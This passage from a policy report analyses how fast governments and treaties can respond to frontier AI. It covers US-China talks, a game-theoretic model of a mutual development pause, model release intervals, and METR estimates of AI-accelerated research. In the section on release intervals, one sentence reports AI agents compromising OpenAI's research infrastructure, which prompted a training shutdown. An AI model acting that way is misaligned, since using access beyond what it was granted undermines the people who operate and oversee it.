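When a country proposes a tighter limit, the protocol's secretariat sends the proposal to all the parties at least six months before they meet. The parties commission scientific and technical assessments at least every four years and base their decision on them. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The new limit binds every party six months after the official notice goes out, without ratification.

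The parties used both routes at one meeting in London in June 1990. They adjusted the protocol's planned 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals to a complete phase-out by 2000. This adjustment took effect in March 1991, about eight months later. They also adopted an amendment adding new chemicals, which entered into force in August 1992, after 25 months, and bound only the countries that had ratified it. In 1992 the parties brought the phase-out deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

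An adjustment takes about a year at best, with six months' notice before the decision and another six months after it, which is fast for a treaty but slow compared with frontier AI. It also works only for something the treaty already names and measures. The parties to an AI treaty could use it to lower a compute threshold that had become too high, but they would probably need an amendment to cover the extra computation that newer models use when they answer, which Bengio and colleagues say current thresholds miss. Governments would also have to accept in advance that other countries could tighten their obligations, a large concession for the two leading AI powers. Governments can also avoid a new negotiation by agreeing beforehand on the consequence of a violation, as they did with the UN sanctions on Iran that returned in 2025.

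### Where AI talks stand in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed this to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced the agreement and a regular dialogue on AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

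Five days is quick, but the two governments agreed only to set up a channel. In mid-November, public statements still left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). For comparison, Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement in June 1963 and had the line working about ten weeks later.

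A working channel could shorten the observation lag for incidents in the other country, but not the lag inside a company, because a government can only pass on what its developers have told it or what it has found out itself. An alert also would not oblige any developer to act.

Binding limits look much further away. Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news story carried by ChinaTechNews, adds that President Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety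 Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That principle covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit which models companies can develop.

In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a broader AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Under the proposed "Manchester Compact", people would have to be able to override AI systems, developers would disclose incidents, and outsiders would check that models are safe (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*). The leaders' summit is set for November 27 and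 28, 2027 (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*), 14 months after Burnham's statement. The Pandemic Agreement took about that long to get from its first proposal to formal talks.

The compact faces opposition as well as a tight schedule. A White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The Greek news site Enikos, summarising Politico's reporting, also lists China's ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles (*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, 2026). Even if countries agree to the compact, it might not be binding, because G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, which countries then carry out through their own laws or ignore.

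Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The bill might then fit the international principles better. But waiting for the summit would add its 14 months to the time the bill takes, although ministers could work on both at once.

None of these efforts would limit how fast companies develop AI. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI either.

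### Why growth in computing power puts a clock on restraint

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, considers how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to stop developing stronger models. Gan argues that such a pause becomes harder to sustain as both sides install more chips, even if neither cheats.

In Gan's main example, one country is six months ahead. The other initially gets 81% of its progress from copying the leader's methods and the rest from its own research. If only the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of methods to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader that halted alone, by domestic law, would therefore lose its lead after a year, but one that only slowed down could keep it for longer. In a mutual pause, the leader has those 12 months to discover a secret programme and restart its own.

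Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause. Returns to extra computing power diminish, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so the follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it started one year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though neither country's best model has improved.

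Whether anyone would cheat depends on what each side stands to gain, and Gan chooses illustrative values for this. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, both countries race. With a probability p of getting caught, cheating is worth

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This equals 2.5, the value of complying, when p is about 32%. Inspectors therefore need roughly a one-in-three chance of finding a secret programme before it catches up. When catching up takes less time, they must search harder for the same chance. In the model, the required monitoring intensity is 0.383 divided by the catch-up time in months.

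Monitoring also costs money. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and each unit of monitoring costs it 27, so neither will pay for more than about 0.056 units (1.5/27). That much monitoring provides enough deterrence only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months. In the example, catching up takes less time than that from month 18.9 onwards, so voluntary cooperation can no longer hold.

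The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
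| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

### How well the assumptions hold up

The mechanism is persuasive. If chips accumulate during a pause, either side could break out faster later, and measuring existing models would not reveal this. The dates deserve much less weight, because Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, and several of the choices behind them seem to favor the agreement.

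One is the standard of verification. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats would succeed 68% of the time. This is acceptable in the model because cheating gains nothing on average, but a government worried about its security would probably want better odds. If it insisted on a 50% chance of catching a secret programme, the catch-up time in Gan's formula would have to be about 12.5 months for the same money. The follower needs only 12 months to catch up on the first day of the pause, so the agreement could not start.

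In the main example, a country can also restart as soon as it discovers cheating. By the same formula, a delay in restarting of more than about five months rules out cooperation from the beginning. Lifting a restriction should be quicker than writing one, but officials would first have to confirm that the finding was real. Gan assumes that every finding is true. Real inspectors would raise some false alarms, and acting on one could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

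The risks that governments perceive matter even more. In Gan's main example, they see a 40% chance of catastrophe if both race and a 10% chance if both comply. Much of the rest of the model comes from a scenario with far more extreme figures, 80% and 2.3%. With those figures, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first prefer to do nothing, because joining the race would be too dangerous. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately.

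The clock may also be too strict because Gan treats the leader as having lost once the follower passes the leader's frozen model. Yet in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a leader that never responds to the cheating still reaches the final milestone first after restarting on schedule. If a brief lead is worth little, the follower has much less reason to break out than the model implies.

Gan also takes the growth of computing power as given, although a pause might slow it because companies would have less reason to buy chips for training. Governments could also limit it directly. Under Gan's formula for two equal countries, cooperation could last until about month 22 instead of month 12.4 if computing power doubled every 12 months instead of every six. An agreement that stopped the growth would remove this particular time limit on cooperation, but countries would give up more by joining,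 and inspectors would need to track new chips as well as existing ones.

Longer pauses would depend heavily on such terms. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. The six years before the pause would leave time to ratify the agreement and build an inspection system. The five-year pause would last longer than any of the periods in Gan's main example.

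Preparation matters because Gan assumes that inspectors are already at work on the first day. The NPT took 23 months from entry into force to its first safeguards agreement, and a similar delay would last longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Inspectors for the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention were ready in advance, so a delay like theirs would take up a month or two of that time.

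## How fast do frontier models change, and how much faster could automated research make them change?

US agencies typically need one to four years to make a rule, and the EU took more than three years to adopt its AI Act. In 2025 and early 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a new frontier model reach outside testers about every 11 weeks, and the length of the software tasks that such models could complete doubled every three to four months. Progress may also be getting faster. Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as quickly since October 2025 as they did before, and AI's contribution to the research may be the main reason.

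### How often new models appear

Developers publish small models, specialised versions and minor updates alongside their best models, so any count of releases depends on what qualifies. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, logs the ones it has measured on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A release counts here if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google made the model and METR logged it. The table leaves out gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI gave away.

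| METR published a measurement | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 4, 2025 | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | – | – |
| August 6, 2025 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | – |
| September 30, 2025 | – | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – |
| November 19, 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | – | – |
| December 19, 2025 | – | Claude Opus 4.5 | – |
| February 3, 2026 | – | – | Gemini 3 Pro |
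| February 4, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | – | – |
| February 20, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | – |
| April 10, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | – | – |
| April 15, 2026 | – | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| May 8, 2026 | – | Claude Mythos Preview | – |

These dates only approximate release dates, because METR normally needs at least a week or two to test a model. According to *The Autonomous Frontier*, a chapter of an online book, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, 25 days before it entered the log. The log can also be off by a day, since it lists GPT-5 on August 6, the day before OpenAI released it.

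| Developer | Days between successive dates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 112, 105, 77, 16, 49 | 77 days |
| Anthropic | 124, 55, 80, 63, 77 | 77 days |
| Google | 71 | Too few to say |
| All three together | 11 intervals, from 1 to 112 | 30 days |

The true release intervals are probably shorter, because METR does not test every notable model. In May 2026, it had no measurement for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, which were already public. The most recent interval at Anthropic was about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 to late September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9.

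Releases also bunch together. *The November Revolution*, another chapter of the same book, describes 24 days in late 2025 during which four developers each advanced the frontier. If a regulator had begun studying the best available model at the start of that period, it would no longer have been the best by the end.

At the median interval, one developer produces between four and five frontier models a year, and the three together produce about 12. A typical US rule takes 12 months to go from published draft to final version, so it would take effect four or five models after the one regulators had in mind.

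### Why release intervals mislead

The table counts each release equally, but some changed very little. METR estimated that GPT-5.2 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about six and a half hours, and its estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex was almost the same. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, logged on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, was about 12 hours, more than double that for Opus 4.5.

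The interval between releases is also much shorter than the time it takes to develop a model, because companies work on several at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-5.5 came at the end of a two-year research effort, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A new rule might therefore take effect when a model is late in its development and expensive to change, even if the company has not yet announced it.

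Release dates also depend on decisions unrelated to how capable a company's best model is. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down part of its training system on July 20, 2026, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure. The company paused one kind of training on its next models for two weeks and placed further restrictions on its Astra model in August. Someone tracking only releases could mistake such precautions for a slowdown in research.

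Observers are more likely to miss an acceleration when companies keep their strongest models private. Mowshowitz points out that a chart of Anthropic's public models is consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no other change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes the company's unreleased models.

### How fast capabilities grow

METR's main measure, the time horizon, expresses a model's ability in human working time. METR records how long skilled people take to complete many of its software tasks. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, and it usually finishes much sooner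 than a person would.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for this measure, depending on where the trend starts. The table also shows how much the time horizon would grow during a typical 12-month US rulemaking and during the 24-month response in the invented example.

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
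| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | About 300 times |

The choice of trend matters more than any plausible saving in rulemaking time. Models would change more in 12 months under the fastest trend than in 24 months under the slowest. A more recent report, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes a doubling every four months, near the middle of the range.

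Short comparisons between two models are much less reliable. *The Autonomous Frontier* calls the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 the fastest sustained improvement METR had recorded, because the time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes in about three months. A few weeks later, METR re-estimated both models on a larger set of tasks and got 3 hours 34 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes, an increase of 50% instead of a doubling.

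The longer trend is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error matters less for a comparison of speeds, which depends mainly on the doubling time. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

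The measure is also running out of hard tasks. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026, and people had completed only five of the 31 longest ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Still, METR rated the newest models as borderline above its bar for this kind of task and models from a year earlier as clearly below it. Progress on work that needs judgement may therefore be real but slower, and nobody yet has a dependable doubling time for it.

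The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, or about four months of progress at that rate. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, apparently with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

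### From faster coding to faster progress

Here, "research speedup" means that AI makes the models themselves improve faster. This is easy to confuse with AI helping programmers produce code faster, or helping researchers get more done overall, including choosing experiments and interpreting results.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose it takes half the time on each project, and AI makes it eight times faster. If a project needs as much code as before, the project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of the original time. The researcher finishes projects 1.8 times as fast, and would finish them only twice as fast even if coding took no time.

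METR (2026) made a more generous calculation in July for Anthropic, where staff were producing eight times as much code. It assumed that the extra code has some value, for example because researchers can build tools or try variations they would once have skipped. If coding took half of their time before AI, a standard economic formula implies that AI multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate could be too high because METR assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, or too low because it assumed that AI helped only with coding.

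Surveys show a similar gap between speed and results. In May, METR (2026) reported that people using AI tools gave a median estimate of working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

Doubling research output does not double the rate at which researchers find better methods, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, if computing power follows its earlier trend, the rate of finding better methods rises with the square root of research output. Better methods are also only one source of progress, because companies train models with more computing power each year.

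Applying this to METR's July estimate shows how much of the original eightfold gain remains. The last step uses a weighted average. If better methods normally account for a share *a* of progress and now arrive *m* times as fast, overall progress runs at *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) times its old pace.

| Step | Assumption | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced | Reported at Anthropic | 8 times |
| Research output | Coding took half of researchers' time | 2.8 times |
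| Rate of finding better methods | Research work and experiments matter equally | 1.7 times |
| Growth in capabilities | Better methods supply half to two-thirds of progress | 1.3 to 1.5 times |

The final range is only as reliable as the assumptions, but some of the gain is lost at each step whatever the exact numbers are. A company could truthfully report producing eight times as much code while its models improved less than one and a half times as fast as before.

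OpenAI's figures mostly concern the middle of this chain. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 18, reports how the company's agents handled real research tasks inside the company. In October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's earlier figures, which end in July, show that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention.

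A doubled success rate does not mean research goes twice as fast, because staff have to check the agents' work and someone still has to do the 54% of tasks that the agents failed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI was running a record number of experiments per researcher. That is closer to a measure of research output, but it does not show how many of those experiments led to a better model.

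### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on capability growth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, staffing and computing power. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

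The main calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which covers released and unreleased models. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reproduces a chart that shows the annual gain rising from about 15 points to about 29. The result depends a good deal on how one analyses the scores.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
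| METR's alternative choices, such as how hard each test is | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR gives two possible explanations for the estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so that adding the others distorts the trend. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. Progress speeds up in every version, but a speedup of 1.1 times would hardly matter for lawmakers, while one of 2.9 times would be too fast for most of the procedures described earlier.

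The public indexes show less of a change, possibly because they measure different things. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, has no definite explanation but suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's comes mainly from mathematics. Todd would give more weight to Anthropic's index because coding skill contributes more directly to further AI research. Anthropic's tests might therefore be a better guide to future acceleration but a worse guide to the general ability of its current models.

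METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is consistent with this, dating the large AI-driven acceleration to about the summer of 2026. If the 80% guess is right, only part of the factor of two is a research speedup in the sense used here. AI's own contribution is then about 2^0.8, or 1.7 times, which is also the figure the AI Futures Project uses.

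Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR took no payment for the assessment and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period. The public still has to trust METR's judgement about what caused the gains, because the published scores alone don't show how much came from AI and how much from better data or new staff.

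Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, works backwards from its result. For capabilities to grow twice as fast, Anthropic would have to find better methods about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 and squares it to estimate that AI must multiply researchers' effective labour by four to nine. Today's multiplier would have to be higher, perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12.

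That is far more than the 2.8 that METR inferred from coding in July. Models improved between July and October, but the difference probably also means that AI now helps a great deal with work other than coding. If it doesn't, either the index exaggerates the acceleration or other causes explain more of it than METR believes. The redacted evidence might show which explanation is right. METR reported that AI could not yet, on its own, contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

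### Projections of further acceleration

The AI Futures Project built a model of how such feedback could develop. It tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, and estimates how much each stage of automation requires. One stage, the Automated Coder, arrives when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A later stage, the Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team with no AI.

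It is hard to estimate how far away those stages are. The original model extrapolated METR's time horizon, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speedup, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, with a doubling time of six months, a speedup of 2 would become 3 after six months, 5 after a year and 9 after 18 months.

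The group's forecasts have moved about in 2026:

| Date | What the group concluded |
|---|---|
| February | Measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario |
| April | Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| July | Preliminary newer data put progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace |
| August | Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
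| November | All the authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the February and July figures, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the April change. The November forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relies heavily on METR's assessment. That update calculates that if METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario.

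That revision took less than three months, and its main cause was a single assessment whose key evidence is secret. Both are reasons for caution about the date. The speed is also a problem for lawmakers, because the experts' expected date moved closer by a year or more in less time than an average US agency takes to analyse comments on a draft. A legislature that started work in August assuming it had until 2029 would have needed a new plan by November.

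### What could limit the speedup

The main reason to doubt that this feedback will keep strengthening is that experiments take computing power and time. Suppose 60% of the time needed for an improvement is spent waiting for experiments and training runs. Even if AI made everything else instantaneous, progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6).

Whether this is right depends on how well research labour can substitute for experiments. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, it substitutes fairly well. With the same computing power, 100 times as much labour makes the search for better methods ten times as fast, perhaps because better researchers choose more informative experiments or learn more from small ones. If labour and experiments are close to perfect complements, as in the 60% example, adding labour soon gives almost no further speedup. The evidence so far doesn't distinguish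 these two possibilities very well, because both allow a speedup of 1.7.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR considered. The limits look more serious beyond a year, because Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training computing power and human research staff to slow, which would reduce progress before counting any help from AI.

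*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the projections on different grounds. It compares benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks employees actually give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and that horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts would predict.

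This is strong evidence that a time horizon of many hours does not mean an agent can do a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding at Anthropic. Some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible, which would lower even a perfect agent's success rate. Anthropic might also be ahead of the other two companies, and it has not published comparable data. And agents can speed up research considerably even if they often fail, as long as staff can spot the failures easily.

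The evidence supports a research speedup of 1.3 to 2 times at one leading company, on tasks with clear answers. Higher figures are based on projections. Nobody has yet measured the speedup for the less well-defined work that further automation probably depends on.

### Converting delay into progress

A speedup changes what a given delay means. If a rule takes L months to arrive and capabilities improve at s times their old pace throughout, developers make

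s × L

months of progress, measured at the old pace, before the rule binds them. For a delay of 18 months, that is 18 months of progress at the old pace, 36 months if progress is twice as fast and 90 months if it is five times as fast. The table applies the same calculation to some durations from earlier sections. The column for 1.4 uses METR's estimate for all developers, and the column for 5 is purely illustrative.

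| Delay | s = 1 | s = 1.4 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (China's generative AI measures) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| 12 months (US rule, median from draft to final) | 12 | 17 | 24 | 60 |
| 18 months | 18 | 25 | 36 | 90 |
| 24 months (invented response) | 24 | 34 | 48 | 120 |
| 38 months (EU AI Act, proposal to signature) | 38 | 53 | 76 | 190 |

By the same calculation, a government that wanted to allow no more progress than 18 months brought at the old pace would have to respond within nine months if progress were twice as fast, and within 3.6 months if it were five times as fast. China's measures, the fastest case in the earlier comparison, would narrowly miss the 3.6-month limit.

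A single value of s treats progress as equally fast everywhere, although METR's figure of 2 is for well-specified tasks at one company. A rule about software attacks might face a higher s than a rule about AI systems that give strategic advice. Progress also comes in steps, so more can change during a short delay than the formula predicts if a model like Mythos arrives in that time, and less can change during a longer delay that falls between such models.

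The larger omission is that s will change during the delay. Total progress is then the average value of s multiplied by the length of the delay. If experiments become a bottleneck and s falls steadily from 2 to 1 over 18 months, the average is 1.5 and developers make 27 months of progress, instead of the 36 they would make if s stayed at 2. If automation speeds up further automation and s rises steadily from 2 to 5, the average is 3.5 and they make 63 months of progress. Because progress is then fastest at the end of the delay, bringing the rule forward by three months would mean about 14 fewer months of progress before it took effect, compared with six fewer if s had stayed at 2.

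## How fast can governments act when they hurry?

Most of the rules timed so far came from governments that were not in much of a hurry. In an emergency, a US agency can publish a rule that becomes binding the same day, and Congress has passed a major law within three weeks. Acting this fast requires an existing legal power or a crisis too serious to ignore. In 2026, governments often responded to AI within a few months, but mostly with voluntary measures.

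### The quick routes in US law

The president can act fastest, by executive order. An executive order is a written instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress or public comment. It can impose duties on companies only through a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Commerce Department to use one such statute, the Defense Production Act, to require reports from companies training the largest models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

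An agency can issue an interim final rule, which is binding immediately, and take comments afterwards. To skip the usual proposal, the agency normally has to find "good cause", meaning that prior notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and explain why in the published rule. According to an August 2026 GAO review, agencies tend to call comment impracticable when a statute sets a tight deadline, contrary to the public interest in emergencies, and unnecessary for technical corrections or when a statute has already fixed the content. Agencies can also use good cause to waive the usual wait before a rule takes effect, which is 30 days, or 60 for a major rule.

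Governments sometimes hurry because companies need time to prepare. Congress banned many surprise medical bills starting in January 2022, and four federal bodies issued an interim final rule in July 2021 to implement the ban. They acknowledged that they might have finished notice and comment by January, but insurers and hospitals would then have had too little time to comply.

Courts read the good cause exception narrowly, and an agency that has known about a problem for years may struggle to persuade a judge that it had no time to take public comments. The exception also removes only a procedural step, so an agency with no statutory authority over frontier developers cannot gain it by declaring an emergency.

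Agencies can avoid prior comment in a few other ways. Rules about military or foreign affairs are exempt, and Congress can exempt a particular programme. An agency can also publish a direct final rule, but it must withdraw the rule if anyone submits an adverse comment, so this would be very unlikely to work for a rule that AI companies oppose.

### How often agencies skip the proposal

Between January 2013 and January 2025, federal agencies published 1,177 major rules. GAO found that they issued 128 of these (11%) without first publishing a proposal, and 116 of the 128 were interim final rules. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116, or 71%. For nearly all the others, they relied on a general exemption or a specific statute.

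Agencies asked for comments afterwards on 115 of the 116 interim rules. GAO's previous review had found that they did so for only 63% of major rules issued without a proposal from 2003 to 2010. Even so, agencies had replaced only 52 of the 116 with final versions, so an interim rule can stay in force for years.

The 11% also overstates how readily agencies skip the proposal, because 55 of the 128 rules responded to COVID-19. Excluding those, agencies skipped it for about six major rules a year. Thirty of the pandemic rules carried out a single programme of forgivable loans to small businesses, for which Congress had waived prior comment. A rule that made developers delay a profitable model would be far more likely to end up in court than one that lent companies money.

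Agencies also reported less analysis when they hurried. Only 33% of the interim rules that offered relief from the pandemic reported their expected economic effects, compared with 93% of the interim rules issued before it. GAO counted how often agencies used the good cause exception but did not judge whether they were right to use it.

An interim final rule would help the invented agency from the earlier example, which took 12 months to write and adopt its rule and waited two more for it to take effect. If preparing the draft took half of the 12 months, as GAO's older cases suggest, an interim final rule would save about six months of comment and revision and the two-month wait, cutting the total response from 24 months to 16. With an end point 18 months after the milestone, the rule would be two months early instead of six months late. But a research speedup of more than about 1.13 (18/16)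 would make it late again.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued an interim final rule in November 2026 to close a gap in its restrictions on AI chips. Chinese companies needed a licence to buy the most advanced US chips, but they could rent the same chips in data centres in third countries. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

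The bureau took the final steps quickly, filing the rule on November 16 and putting it into effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Comments are due by January 19, 2027. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, to get a licence. That deadline is less than a month after comments close, so the bureau may not have answered objections by then.

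Dille (2026) calls the Commerce Department's AI remote access rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had recently resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia (*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The government seems to have acted within days of the scandal, but it had started work on the rule much earlier. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as overdue before it appeared. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of a House committee said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

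| Starting point | Time until the rule was in force |
|---|---|
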